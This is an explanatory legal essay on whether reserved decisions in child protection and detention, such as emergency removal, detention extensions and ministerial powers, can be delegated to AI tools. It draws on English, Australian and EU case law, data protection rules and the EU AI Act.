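# Which decisions in child protection and detention must stay with accountable people, and what can be delegated to AI

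## Legal authority, delegation and the course of a case

Child protection law and detention law allow public authorities to take a child from its parents or detain a person. Legislatures usually give these powers to a particular kind of person or body, such as a constable, a police custody officer, a local authority or a judge. Public bodies also increasingly use software in these cases. *A New 'Machinery of Government'?* (Miller, 2023) lists child protection and policing among the fields where governments already rely on automated tools. Paul Miller is the Ombudsman of New South Wales, who oversees the conduct of government agencies in that Australian state. The legal question is how much of a case such tools may take over, and which steps are reserved decisions, meaning decisions that only a specified person, office or court may make.

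A council may let software draft a letter to a parent. If the draft is accurate and an employee sends it, it matters little who wrote the first version. But an order to detain someone can be invalid because the wrong person made it. In 1973 a junior minister, instead of the Secretary of State, made the order that interned Gerry Adams in Northern Ireland. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held the order invalid for that reason, without requiring Adams to show that it was unjustified, and quashed his convictions for trying to escape.

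### Legal authority

Legal authority is a power that a statute or a court gives to a named office, to be used on stated grounds and subject to review. Section 44 of the *Children Act 1989*, which applies in England and Wales, is a typical example. Any person may apply for an emergency protection order, but only the court can make one. The main ground is reasonable cause to believe that the child is likely to suffer significant harm without the order. A social worker who is certain, and correct, that a child is in danger still needs the court to make the order.

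Miller describes much the same requirement for Australian administrators and calls it proper authorisation. The law must provide a power to make the decision, the decision-maker must hold that power, and the decision must fall within its scope. The holder must be a legal person, either a human or a body such as a statutory corporation, because only a legal person can exercise powers and bear obligations. Miller concludes that nobody can grant or delegate a statutory function to an automated system, which in law is an object. Parliament can still expressly authorise the use of computers. Section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998 permits their use in making benefit decisions, though the barristers' magazine Counsel pointed out in 2025 that the section presumes humans are responsible for operating them.

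A correct decision can be unlawful because of how someone reached it. The UK Supreme Court explained why at length in *Lumba* (2011), a case about foreign prisoners whom the Home Office had detained pending deportation. Between April 2006 and September 2008, officials had applied a secret policy that was harsher than the published one. The courts accepted that the two claimants would have stayed in detention under the published policy too, given the risk that they would abscond or reoffend. The trial judge and the Court of Appeal had held the detention lawful for that reason.

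A majority of the Supreme Court disagreed. Lord Dyson reasoned that false imprisonment has only two ingredients, imprisonment and the absence of lawful authority for it. Once a claimant proves the imprisonment, the detainer has to justify it, and cannot do so by relying on a lawful decision that it could have made but did not. Lord Dyson said the law "does not permit history to be rewritten in this way". He drew on an earlier case in which the police had missed a detention review required by statute. The detention was unlawful from then until the next review, and whether a timely review would have freed the man was "nothing to the point".

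According to the court's press summary, each man received only £1 in nominal damages because the outcome was inevitable, and three justices dissented on liability. Lord Dyson also accepted that a detainee has no claim for false imprisonment merely because an internal policy calls for an official of one grade and an official of another grade makes the decision. Together with *Adams*, this suggests that the source of the requirement matters a great deal. A department has leeway with its own staffing rules that it does not have with a statute that names the decision-maker.

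In a written statement to the UK Parliament, *The Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* (2025), the British government disputed the court's reading of the internment legislation and argued that Adams's detention would have been "precisely the same" had the Secretary of State decided. The bill would treat the junior ministers' orders as the Secretary of State's own. It has passed its second reading in the House of Lords, as The Irish Times reported in *Troubles legislation passes second reading in House of Lords despite Conservative amendment* (2026), but is not yet law. The bill seems to support the basic rule, because ministers who think the outcome was right have still asked Parliament to supply the authority after the event.

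### Two meanings of "non-delegable duty"

Delegation means letting someone or something else exercise a power or perform a duty that the law gave you. Lawyers call some duties "non-delegable", a term they use in two different senses.

In public law, a personal power is one that its holder must exercise in person. If a deputy exercises it, the act is invalid, as in *Adams*. Most ministerial powers are not personal, because under the *Carltona* principle, an English rule named after a 1943 case, officials may normally exercise a minister's powers in the minister's name.

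In tort law, the law of compensation for civil wrongs, the phrase concerns who pays. In July 2000 a ten-year-old girl got into difficulty during a school swimming lesson in Basildon, Essex, and suffered a serious brain injury. The swimming teacher and the lifeguard worked for an independent contractor, and a body that hires a contractor is not usually liable for the contractor's negligence. But in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that the education authority had a duty to ensure that whoever taught its pupils took proper care, so it would be liable if the girl went on to prove negligence. Lord Sumption said that the work itself "may well be delegable, and usually is", but the responsibility stays with the authority.

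Lord Sumption tied this duty to fairly narrow conditions:

- The injured person is a child, a patient or someone else who is especially dependent on the defendant. He thought prisoners a likely example.
- That person is already in the defendant's custody or care.
- They have no control over how the defendant chooses to do its job.
- The defendant has passed part of that job to a third party, along with the control over the person that goes with it.
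- The third party is negligent in doing that very job.

An education authority that merely had to arrange transport was therefore not liable for a careless taxi firm.

Suppose a council pays a company to watch over the children in its residential homes with an AI monitoring system. On the reasoning in *Woodland*, the council would probably be liable for the company's negligence. That would not allow the company or its system to decide which children to take into care, because liability in tort confers no public power on anyone. The conditions in *Woodland* would also be hard to meet if a program wrongly marked a report about a child as low risk and the child came to harm, because a child who is only the subject of a report still lives at home, outside the council's custody. So saying that the council remains liable does not safely answer every concern about delegation, even when liability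 is the only concern.

### Four parts of a decision

"The decision" often refers to several activities that different people carry out. For example, when police in England want to hold a suspect for more than 24 hours without charge, officers gather facts, including the evidence so far and anything the suspect or a solicitor wants to say. The investigating officer recommends more time, and a superintendent decides whether to allow it. Somebody must then answer for the decision, first by giving the detainee the grounds for it and later, if the detainee sues, by proving in court that the detention was lawful.

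Software can gather much of the information for a decision and make some of the recommendations. A tool that informs a person's decision is called decision support, and the law has long allowed its human equivalent. Miller notes that administrators may draw on scientific or medical experts, and may sometimes adopt an expert's finding as part of their own decision. He expects courts to accept some automated tools on the same basis, depending on the statute and the tool. A legal person remains answerable for the decision throughout, because a claimant cannot sue a program.

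Gathering facts influences the decision, because the superintendent or judge sees only what someone has collected. If a summary of a family's file leaves out the grandmother who offered to take the child in, the judge may never think to ask about her. Miller adds that a mistake in turning legal rules into code is likely to recur across many cases and can be hard for anyone affected to notice.

A common form of decision support is the risk score, a number computed from records to predict an event, such as a child's later removal from home or a missed court date in a bail case. In Britain, for example, Counsel describes how the Department for Work and Pensions trained a model on past fraudulent benefit claims for advance payments. The model scores each new claimant, and staff review the claims that score above a threshold. Staff make the final decision, but whoever set the threshold has already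 decided who comes under suspicion. The department's own fairness analyses found statistically significant disparities by age, nationality, reported illness and whether the claimant was part of a couple.

The line between recommending and deciding can also blur in practice through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. A custody officer who follows the score every time is no longer deciding, even if the form records the decision as the officer's. In legal terms, the officer may be fettering a discretion, which means unlawfully binding oneself in advance, for example by always applying a policy or a score. According to Miller, Australian law judges a system by its effect rather than its design, so a tool's outputs are unlawful if administrators no longer exercise genuine discretion once it is introduced, even if a person approves each output.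 Decisions must therefore keep what is usually called meaningful human involvement, which is participation by someone with the authority, information and time to reach a different result.

### Who acts when

The holder of the power changes several times in the course of a case. For England and Wales, the main steps are these:

| Step | Who holds the power | Ground or limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Child protection** | | |
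| Report | Anyone may refer a child to the local authority | Concern for the child |
| Screening | Local authority | Whether the report calls for investigation |
| Investigation | Local authority | Reasonable cause to suspect significant harm |
| Emergency removal without an order | A constable | Reasonable cause to believe significant harm is otherwise likely; 72 hours at most |
| Emergency protection order | The court | The court must be satisfied of the statutory grounds |
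| Care order | The court | Application by the local authority or another authorised person |
| **Police detention** | | |
| Arrest | Usually a constable | Reasonable grounds to suspect an offence |
| Detention at the station | Custody officer | Time needed to decide whether the evidence supports a charge |
| Periodic review | Review officer | Whether detention is still necessary |
| Extension from 24 to 36 hours | Superintendent or above | Indictable offences only |
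| Detention without charge beyond 36 hours | Magistrates' court | Warrant of further detention |

A child protection case usually begins with a report. In much of the United States and Australia, the law requires mandated reporters, such as teachers and doctors, to report abuse they know of or suspect. In England, the report goes to the local authority's children's social care service, under the statutory guidance *Working together to safeguard children* (2026). The authority then screens the report to decide whether to investigate. The authority as a body is responsible for both screening and investigation, so its employees necessarily do the work, and there is more room for argument about what tools they may use.

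Removal is a protective intervention, a compulsory step to protect a child, and the law specifies more closely who may carry it out. A constable may remove a child immediately, without asking a court. Leeds City Council's *What are Police Powers of Protection?* explains that this power is often wrongly called a "police protection order", although only courts make orders. The distinction mattered in *Langley v Liverpool City Council* (2006), which the UK Supreme Court discussed in *Lumba*. A constable took a child under the police power although the council already had an emergency protection order. He had the power, but he was wrong to use it because he had not considered whether there were compelling reasons to act instead of leaving the council to carry out the court's order. The Chief Constable was liable to the child for false imprisonment.

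Longer police detention requires a more senior or more independent decision-maker. Under section 37 of the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984*, the custody officer decides whether there is enough evidence to charge the suspect. If there is not, the officer must release the suspect unless there are reasonable grounds for believing that further detention is necessary to secure evidence or to obtain it by questioning. *PACE Code C* (2023), the code of practice for police detention under that Act, covers the later decisions. The review officer and the superintendent must normally be present at the station. Before authorising more time, they must give the detainee a chance to object, unless the detainee is asleep at a routine review. To detain someone beyond 36 hours, the police must bring the person before magistrates, unless the court allows a live video link, and provide written reasons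 for needing the extra time. The officer or court making the decision at each stage can release the detainee.

Immigration detention has no such series of steps at the start. The Immigration Act 1971 gives the Secretary of State discretion to detain people pending deportation, and Home Office officials exercise it in the minister's name.

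## How to tell whether a power can be delegated

Home Office officials can lawfully detain people in the Secretary of State's name, but a junior minister could not lawfully make the order that interned Gerry Adams. Both powers belonged to a Secretary of State, and both took away a person's liberty. Courts tell such powers apart by interpreting the statute, and five questions cover most of what they look for:

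1. Whom does the statute name? It may be a minister, an officer of a certain rank, a court, or a public body such as a local authority, which can only act through its staff.
2. Does the statute permit or forbid delegation? If it permits delegation, to whom, and does that include software?
3. Must the holder of the power have a particular state of mind, such as suspecting something or being satisfied of it?
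4. Must the holder do anything in person, such as hear the detainee?
5. How seriously does the power affect someone's liberty or family life?

*Carltona – A Matter of Intention* (McGarry, 2020) explains that, for ministers' powers, English judges treat the answers as evidence of what Parliament intended. Sometimes the wording of the Act is enough to settle the question. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the decision to issue certain interception warrants "must be taken personally by the Secretary of State". At the other extreme, the Social Security Act 1998 expressly permits the use of computers.

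Most statutes fall in between. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, points out in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* (2024) that legislators very often gave no thought to automated decisions, even in modern statutes. He also warns that permission to delegate to a person does not necessarily include permission to "delegate" to a machine.

### The *Carltona* principle

During the Second World War, an assistant secretary in the Ministry of Works and Planning requisitioned a factory owned by a company called Carltona. The regulations gave that power to the Commissioners of Works, in effect a minister, but no minister had personally considered the matter. The Court of Appeal upheld the requisition in 1943.

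Lord Greene's practical reason was that ministers had so many functions that "no minister could ever personally attend to them". His constitutional reason was that the minister still answered to Parliament for whatever officials did, and for any mistake in giving important work to someone too junior. In law, the official's decision was the minister's own. Lawyers therefore often say that *Carltona* does not involve delegation, because the official acts as the minister and does not hold a separate power.

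Even where the statute is silent, the principle has limits, one of which is the official's seniority. In *Oladehinde* (1991), the Home Secretary had authorised two immigration inspectors to issue notices of intention to deport. The House of Lords allowed this, partly because the Immigration Act 1971 expressly barred officials from exercising some other powers but not this one. But Lord Griffiths said the decision had to be made by someone suitably senior, for whom the Home Secretary accepted responsibility. The inspectors had 22 and 24 years of experience (Casale, *Around the Black Box*, LSE Law Review, 2021).

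A power meant as an independent check also can't be delegated to the people it checks. Under the Prison Rules, staff could not segregate a prisoner for more than 72 hours without the Secretary of State's authority. In *Bourgass* (2015), the Prison Service argued that prison authorities could exercise that power themselves, but the UK Supreme Court disagreed. Lord Reed reasoned that the rule existed to protect prisoners, and could do so only if officials independent of the prison reviewed the segregation. By the same reasoning, a prison could hardly satisfy the rule by having its own software confirm its staff's decision.

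### *R v Adams*

Internment allowed the government to detain terrorism suspects in Northern Ireland without trial. Under a 1972 order, detention began with an interim custody order. The authorities then had to release the suspect within 28 days unless the Chief Constable referred the case to a Commissioner, who could order further detention if satisfied that the suspect was involved in terrorism.

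A Minister of State signed the interim order against Adams in July 1973. Adams tried to escape that December and again the following July, and was convicted of both attempts in 1975. He did not appeal at the time. Decades later, the government released a legal opinion from July 1974 which suggested that the Secretary of State had to consider each case personally. Adams got permission to appeal late and lost in the Northern Ireland Court of Appeal in 2018, but the UK Supreme Court unanimously ruled in his favour in May 2020.

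The case depended on two paragraphs of article 4 of the 1972 order. Article 4(1) allowed the Secretary of State to make an interim custody order where it "appears to the Secretary of State that a person is suspected" of involvement in terrorism. Article 4(2) allowed an "interim custody order of the Secretary of State" to be signed by the Secretary of State or by a more junior minister, either a Minister of State or an Under Secretary of State.

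Lord Kerr, writing for the whole court, noted that the drafters had separated making an order from signing it, and saw no obvious reason for this if a junior minister could do both. The drafters had also described the order as the Secretary of State's even when somebody else signed it. He concluded that a junior minister could sign the order but only the Secretary of State could decide to make it.

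Lord Kerr thought the seriousness of the power supported this reading, because detention without trial, possibly without limit of time, was a "momentous" matter that Parliament would have wanted the Secretary of State to decide. He also saw no evidence that the workload would have been impossible. McGarry notes that Merlyn Rees, who later held the office, considered every interim custody order himself from March 1974.

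A power does not have to be exercised personally just because it is serious. Lord Kerr treated seriousness as a clue to Parliament's intention. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, he rejected a 1976 ruling that it was irrelevant. He also distinguished *Doody*, an earlier case about setting the minimum terms of life prisoners. The courts had allowed the Home Secretary to leave that work to others in the department because the statute did not require personal attention and the burden of doing it personally would have been considerable.

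He also doubted whether courts should presume that *Carltona* applies unless a statute excludes it, and preferred instead to examine the legislation's structure and wording and the gravity of the consequences. This remark does not bind later courts because the result did not depend on it, but it drew some of the strongest criticism.

### Criticism of *Adams* and the law in late 2026

Ekins and Laws (2023) argued in *Reversing the Supreme Court's judgment in R v Adams*, a paper for the think tank Policy Exchange, that the judgment was clearly wrong. Laws used to head the office that drafts government bills. On their reading, article 4(2) limited which ministers could act for the Secretary of State, and anyone on the list could both make and sign an order. They added that in 1972 nobody expected a court to investigate who had made the decision, so the signature was the evidence of that. Lord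 Howell, a Northern Ireland minister at the time, recalled that ministers had understood the order this way and that the Secretary of State was often unavailable.

Ekins and Laws also called the defect a technicality, because an independent Commissioner had made a fresh decision to continue the detention. That argument does not cover the first escape attempt, which happened five months before the Commissioner made the detention order in May 1974, according to the UK Supreme Court's case summary.

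In *Escape from Carltona*, a commentary written on the day of the judgment, the legal scholar Daly (2020) found the result quite ordinary. Courts had long accepted that a statute could displace *Carltona* by implication, and Daly thought *Adams* only made explicit that serious consequences count in favour of a personal decision. But he agreed that Lord Kerr's remarks about a presumption were hard to reconcile with the usual understanding of the principle.

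Both readings of article 4 seem possible. The Northern Ireland Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court reached opposite conclusions, though each found the wording clear enough not to consult the parliamentary debates. The gravity of internment may therefore have mattered more than Lord Kerr acknowledged.

Parliament reversed the ruling on interim custody orders through the *Northern Ireland Troubles (Legacy and Reconciliation) Act 2023*, though Adams's convictions remain quashed. Section 46 treats the ministers who could sign these orders as always having had the power to make them. Section 47 bars civil claims and new criminal appeals that argue they lacked it, and rules out compensation for miscarriages of justice.

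The High Court in Northern Ireland then found that both sections breached the European Convention on Human Rights, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *European Convention on Human Rights* (2026). Under the Human Rights Act 1998, such a finding does not repeal an Act of Parliament, but the government at first planned to repeal the sections itself. Ministers changed course after Ekins and Laws publicised the plan in January 2025, and promised to legislate to restore the principle, according to Policy Exchange's *Legislating about Gerry Adams and Carltona*. Oxford Law Faculty's *Professor Richard Ekins' research plays pivotal role in Troubles legislation reform* recounts that the government decided to keep the sections and replace them through clauses 89 and 90 of the Northern Ireland Troubles Bill.

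In May 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for the government in a wider challenge to the 2023 Act. Ministers still wanted the new clauses, to put the *Carltona* point "beyond doubt", according to a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026). MPs passed the bill by 330 votes to 178 in October (The Irish Times, *MPs back Northern Ireland Troubles Bill to deal with legacy of conflict*, 2026). The Lords debated it at second reading on 2 December (4ni, *Lords Debate Northern Ireland Troubles Bill*, 2026).

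Until the bill becomes law, sections 46 and 47 appear to remain in force, and an interim custody order is not invalid merely because a junior minister made it.

The position for other powers is less clear. Ekins and Laws suggested adding a general presumption in favour of *Carltona* to the Interpretation Act 1978, but the 2023 Act contains nothing so broad. The government's statement to the UK Parliament also describes the new clauses as concerning interim custody orders. Ekins and Laws argued that once Parliament had reversed *Adams*, no court could rely on it as correctly decided. That may be true of Lord Kerr's doubts about a presumption, but it is less convincing about treating a power's seriousness as a reason against *Carltona*. Daly points out that the prisoners' liberty already seemed to weigh against *Carltona* in *Bourgass*, five years before *Adams*. An authority whose detention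 power names a particular person would still be wise to have that person decide.

### Screening cases for a personal power

Someone else can also take over a power by deciding which cases its holder sees. Australia's highest court considered this in *Davis v Minister for Immigration* (2023). Under section 351 of the Migration Act 1958, the immigration minister can replace a tribunal's decision with one more favourable to the applicant if the minister thinks this is in the public interest. Only the minister can use the power. The minister must explain each use to Parliament but has no duty to consider any request.

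In 2016 the minister told officials not to pass on requests that they assessed as lacking "unique or exceptional circumstances", as the judgment of the High Court of Australia records. Officials stopped two people's requests on that basis, and both people sued. The court held by six to one that the instructions were invalid. It declared that the officials' decisions exceeded the government's executive power, according to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Constitutional case*.

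Daly's *Personal Ministerial Powers, Delegation and Soft Law* sets out the reasoning. Three of the judges held in a joint judgment that the Act reserved to the minister the decision whether or not to use the power. When officials closed a request because it was unexceptional, they were in effect deciding that the public interest did not call for intervention. The minister did not have to read every request and could have set objective criteria for sorting them. The problem was that officials were making the broad evaluation that the Act gave to the minister. Justice Steward, who dissented, thought the instructions were a sensible way to process requests.

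*Davis* concerned officials, but the reasoning would apply fairly directly to AI triage of requests for a personal power:

- A program could check that a request is complete and that a tribunal has ruled on the case. These are objective criteria.
- A program could probably put urgent requests first, as long as the minister also considers the rest. If nobody ever reaches the bottom of the queue, the ranking works as a refusal.
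- A program that closed requests because it found them unexceptional would be doing what the officials did in *Davis*.

A harder case is when a minister orders staff to close every request that a model scores below 20 out of 100. If developers trained the model to predict which cases a minister would find exceptional, the score replaces the minister's evaluation, even though a numerical cut-off looks objective. A court following *Davis* would probably consider what the score measures as well as how the instruction is worded. The judges in *Davis* disagreed about how much a minister may settle in advance, so the answer is uncertain even in Australia, and the decision does not bind English courts.

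Whether a child protection power can be delegated to software depends partly on who holds it. An English local authority screens reports as an institution, so a screening tool does not take over any individual's personal power, although it may raise other legal problems. But if software rejected weak-looking applications for emergency protection orders before a judge read them, it would in effect be refusing orders that only the court can grant or refuse.

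### State of mind and personal performance

Many powers over children and suspects depend on what someone believes. A constable who removes a child must have reasonable cause to believe the child is in danger. The constable can learn of the danger from a neighbour, a colleague or, presumably, a software alert. But a constable who acted only because a program recommended removal, without knowing why, would struggle to show reasonable cause to believe the child was in danger.

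A decision may also need a mental process even when the statute does not mention one. According to Casale, the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) established that an administrative decision needs both a mental element and some outward expression of it. On that view, a letter that a computer produces on its own may not record any decision. This could harm the recipient as much as the authority. For example, a detainee who received an automated letter promising release might find that nobody had legally decided to release them.

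Casale finds no such requirement in UK law, where courts have usually reviewed the final outcome. Lord Sales treats the matter as open and expects that courts will have to consider whether an automated system's output is a "decision" for the purposes of a particular power.

Software may also decide a smaller question on which a power or duty depends. Casale gives the example of *R (G) v Southwark* (2009), about a council's duty to house a "child in need". She reads Baroness Hale as holding that the duty involved a series of judgments that the council could not delegate, in the public law sense. A council has to act through its staff, so this presumably means it could not hand those judgments to anyone outside the council. If Casale is right, a program that classified a homeless teenager as not "in need" would raise much the same objection as one that refused the teenager housing.

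Some rules also specify how the holder of a power must act. For example, a superintendent must normally be at the station to extend detention. Lawmakers can expressly allow a video link, as they have for some police reviews. Where they have not, an authority takes a risk if it replaces a meeting with a remote or automated process, because the meeting may be part of the protection.

A hearing can bring out information that the decision-maker lacks, but Lord Sales also sees value in being listened to by another human being. He therefore thinks it may be difficult to fit automated decision-making into a process where the law requires a hearing.

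### Whether *Carltona* can cover software

*Carltona* lets an official act as the minister, and Casale argues that courts could also apply it to machine learning, meaning software that finds patterns in data without explicit rules from its programmers. Ordinary delegation moves legal responsibility to the delegate, but a program cannot bear that responsibility. Under *Carltona*, responsibility stays with the minister, as it would if a department left a decision to software.

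Casale aims to restrict the use of these systems. Durham police predicted reoffending with a tool called HART, which had 4.2 million decision points. Even an expert could not easily trace how such a model reached its result, so a claimant would struggle to prove that an irrelevant factor had affected it. Under Casale's approach, the court would ask whether the authority was entitled to delegate the decision at all, a question it can answer without understanding the model.

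She would adapt the existing limits on *Carltona*. Courts could let software take minor decisions but restrict its use where the consequences are serious, as in predicting reoffending. They could assess the software's technical quality instead of an official's seniority. They would also look for a clear line of accountability between the minister and the system, especially if a private company supplied it.

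Casale also considers the opposing view of two American scholars, Coglianese and Lehr, who doubted that courts would treat algorithms like human delegates. They argued that algorithms have no self-interest, that officials control what algorithms are meant to achieve, and that algorithms usually work as measuring tools, which officials may already use. Casale replies that machine learning systems find correlations nobody specified and can keep changing after officials start to use them. The point about correlations is stronger, because many models stay fixed until their developers retrain them. Even a fixed model may rely on patterns that the responsible official cannot identify, so a thermometer or a calculator is a poor comparison.

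Lord Sales is more cautious about extending *Carltona*. He says that a power which passes by implication to a properly authorised official does not necessarily pass to an automated system. Miller goes further and reads Australian law as ruling out any delegation to an object.

The cautious view seems more persuasive for detention and the removal of children. Lord Greene relied on "responsible officials" who worked under a minister and whose competence the minister had to judge. A minister can question an official about a decision and discipline one who made it carelessly. An official can also notice that a case is unusual and ask someone more senior. Even if courts extended *Carltona* to software, the seriousness of these powers would count against using software to exercise them.

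Lord Sales suggests that courts could instead attribute the system's output to the authority that chose to use it. This would stop an authority from blaming its software, but it would not settle whether the authority had the power to decide that way, which he calls the "first and fundamental question". He also compares automation with outsourcing. Some public functions are legitimate only if a human performs them, and he thinks an authority that cannot transfer a function to a contractor should not transfer it to an automated system either.

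### Fettering

The problem is smaller when a person makes each decision and uses software only as an aid. Lord Sales thinks that whether the authority has the power to decide this way "may not be a significant issue". But the person can still fetter the discretion by following the software every time.

In *Lavender* (1970), an English court considered a housing minister's policy of refusing planning permission for certain land whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court held that the policy bound the housing minister so completely that he had not made the decision himself, though Parliament had made him responsible for it. A custody officer who always follows a risk score is in much the same position.

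Lord Sales notes that a consistent policy brings predictability and equal treatment, and that an authority may still follow a general rule if it remains willing to listen to someone with an unusual case. A score could therefore be a starting point. It is less suitable where the law requires an evaluation, such as whether a person is a "danger to the community", or where the model's training data lacked relevant facts.

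Lord Sales suggests that where a statute gives someone a discretion, the rule against fettering it may confine AI to assisting that person, for example by raising "red flags" for closer attention. His conditions for using AI lawfully in this way largely match those for meaningful human involvement, but he also requires the decision-maker to be competent to change the decision and to have considered all the relevant data.

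These conditions may be hard to meet. Casale cites an experiment by Skitka and others in which people who relied on faulty automated advice were right 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people without it. The experiment did not test custody officers or social workers, so the figures cannot be applied directly to them. However, Durham's chief constable acknowledged that officers might be reluctant to depart from HART's result. An authority could better defend its decisions if it recorded how often staff disagreed with the tool and why.

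Lord Sales thinks that if an authority cannot explain how a system helped to make a decision, courts may have to presume the decision was unlawful and require a human official to make it again. For someone already in detention, a fresh decision might justify holding them from then on, but under *Lumba* it would not make the earlier detention lawful.

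## Laws that require a human in automated decisions

Where an authority may lawfully use software, a second set of laws still limits how it can automate decisions, regardless of who holds the power to make them. The European Union and the UK set these limits in their data protection laws. The EU's AI Act adds more, and US federal agencies follow a White House memorandum.

These rules apply in addition to the law on delegation. For example, a right to human review would not make it lawful for a program to issue a warrant of further detention, because only a magistrates' court can issue one.

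### Article 22 and the *SCHUFA* ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), its Article 22 restricts decisions about an individual that are based solely on automated processing and that have legal effects for that person or affect them significantly.

Article 22 of the GDPR allows solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards. A child protection authority could realistically use only the last exception, because it has no contract with the families it investigates and they are rarely free to refuse consent.

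Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a social worker approves every output, the authority can say that a person made the decision and that the article does not apply.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed that loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated OQ's credit score, the agency explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

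The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The barristers' chambers Cloisters points out in *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* that the court relied on the finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The court was also concerned that if the score counted only as preparation, SCHUFA would not have to explain it and the bank usually could not. The law firm Bristows adds in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

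Suppose a city buys risk scores from a company, and its staff investigate almost every family with a high score. Following *SCHUFA*, a court could treat the score as the decision, provided that an investigation significantly affects the family. The argument would be weaker if staff often departed from the score. The court in *SCHUFA* did not specify what percentage of the time lenders must follow a score, and it relied on the referring German court's account of how lenders behaved. A family would need similar evidence about the city's staff, most of which the city would hold.

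### Police decisions in the EU

Police work on crime falls under a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, which each member state must write into its own law. Article 11 requires states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decision and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. The person's consent is not enough to permit such a decision. The article also bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health.

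*SCHUFA* did not concern this directive, but the wording is close enough that courts may well apply the same reasoning to a score used in police custody. Article 11 offers less protection when the mistake favours the suspect. If a low score leads police to release a violent man, the decision is not adverse to him, and his partner would have to show that it was also a decision about her.

### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

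The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote Article 22. Under the new version, a decision counts as solely automated if it was made without "meaningful human involvement". The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, so it includes most risk scores.

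The Act also reversed the default, so organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they inform the person, let them make representations and contest the decision, and offer human intervention. The older prohibition largely survives for decisions that use sensitive data. Child protection files nearly always contain information about health or ethnicity, so to automate a decision a council would generally still need either explicit consent or both a law that requires or authorises the decision and a substantial public interest in using the data.

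The police have separate rules on automated decisions, in the part of the Data Protection Act headed *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Police can withhold the safeguards for certain reasons, such as to avoid obstructing an investigation. If they do, they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

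The same provisions let the Secretary of State make regulations stating that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. In principle, a minister could use this power to rule out rubber-stamping or to declare that a quick sign-off is enough.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, consulted on draft guidance between 31 March and 29 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Two law firms' summaries bring out the points that matter most here:

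- Human involvement must be active and not tokenistic, according to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*.
- A system that only applies rules already set by a human is outside the scope, as Inside Privacy explains in *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. A program that sent every report about a baby straight to a social worker would probably qualify. A model that worked out its own weightings from old cases probably would not.
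- Whether a decision is significant can depend on the person. An organisation that can't reliably tell who will be seriously affected should give everyone the safeguards.

LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, says human review should be "timely, meaningful, and competent". It also notes that review both helps to determine whether a decision is solely automated and is a duty organisations have under data protection law. Genuine review can therefore take a decision outside the rules for solely automated decisions and the rights they give. LOTI adds that other laws still require human review and transparency for many of these decisions.

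Compliance seems patchy. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), published with the draft guidance, refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems somewhat like products, with duties for the organisations that supply or use them. Its strictest duties, short of a ban, apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including several in policing, migration and justice.

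Adding a human decision-maker does not take a system off this list. The system's intended use determines its classification, according to a summary by the legal site datenrecht.ch (*Entwurf der Leitlinien zur Einstufung von Hochrisiko-KI-Systemen*) of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so that oversight can't also be a reason to classify a system as low-risk.

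The Commission's AI Act Service Desk gives examples of high-risk systems. Its *Law Enforcement* page includes a system that scores how likely a young suspect in detention is to reoffend, even though officers consider other information and make the final decision. Its *Migration, asylum and border control management* page includes software that tracks identified people in detention areas and alerts staff, but not software that only detects a disturbance. In justice, the high-risk list covers tools for preparing judicial decisions, according to *High-risk AI systems* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

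Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do not materially influence a decision, such as those that perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task. It never exempts systems that profile people, so most risk scores do not qualify. The Service Desk would exempt a tool that checks whether a probation officer has completed every field of a form, or one that collects and sorts a person's previous convictions. It would also exempt neutral summaries of asylum interviews, but not summaries that assess the applicant's credibility.

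Human involvement matters for some of these exemptions. In its *Essential Services* examples, the Service Desk exempts a tool that summarises medical reports for a benefits decision because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports. If case handlers read only the summaries, that reason no longer applies, and an omission from a summary could easily change the decision.

Article 14 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, guard against automation bias, and override or stop it. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements allow a person to disagree with the system but do not guarantee that anyone will.

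Article 5(1)(d) of the Act also bans using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on their personality traits. AI may still support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts.

The Service Desk reads the ban narrowly. It says the score for young suspects is allowed because police calculate it after detaining them, so there are verifiable facts linked to a crime. But an arrest shows only that an officer had grounds for suspicion. On this reading, the ban protects people in custody much less than people the police have never linked to an offence.

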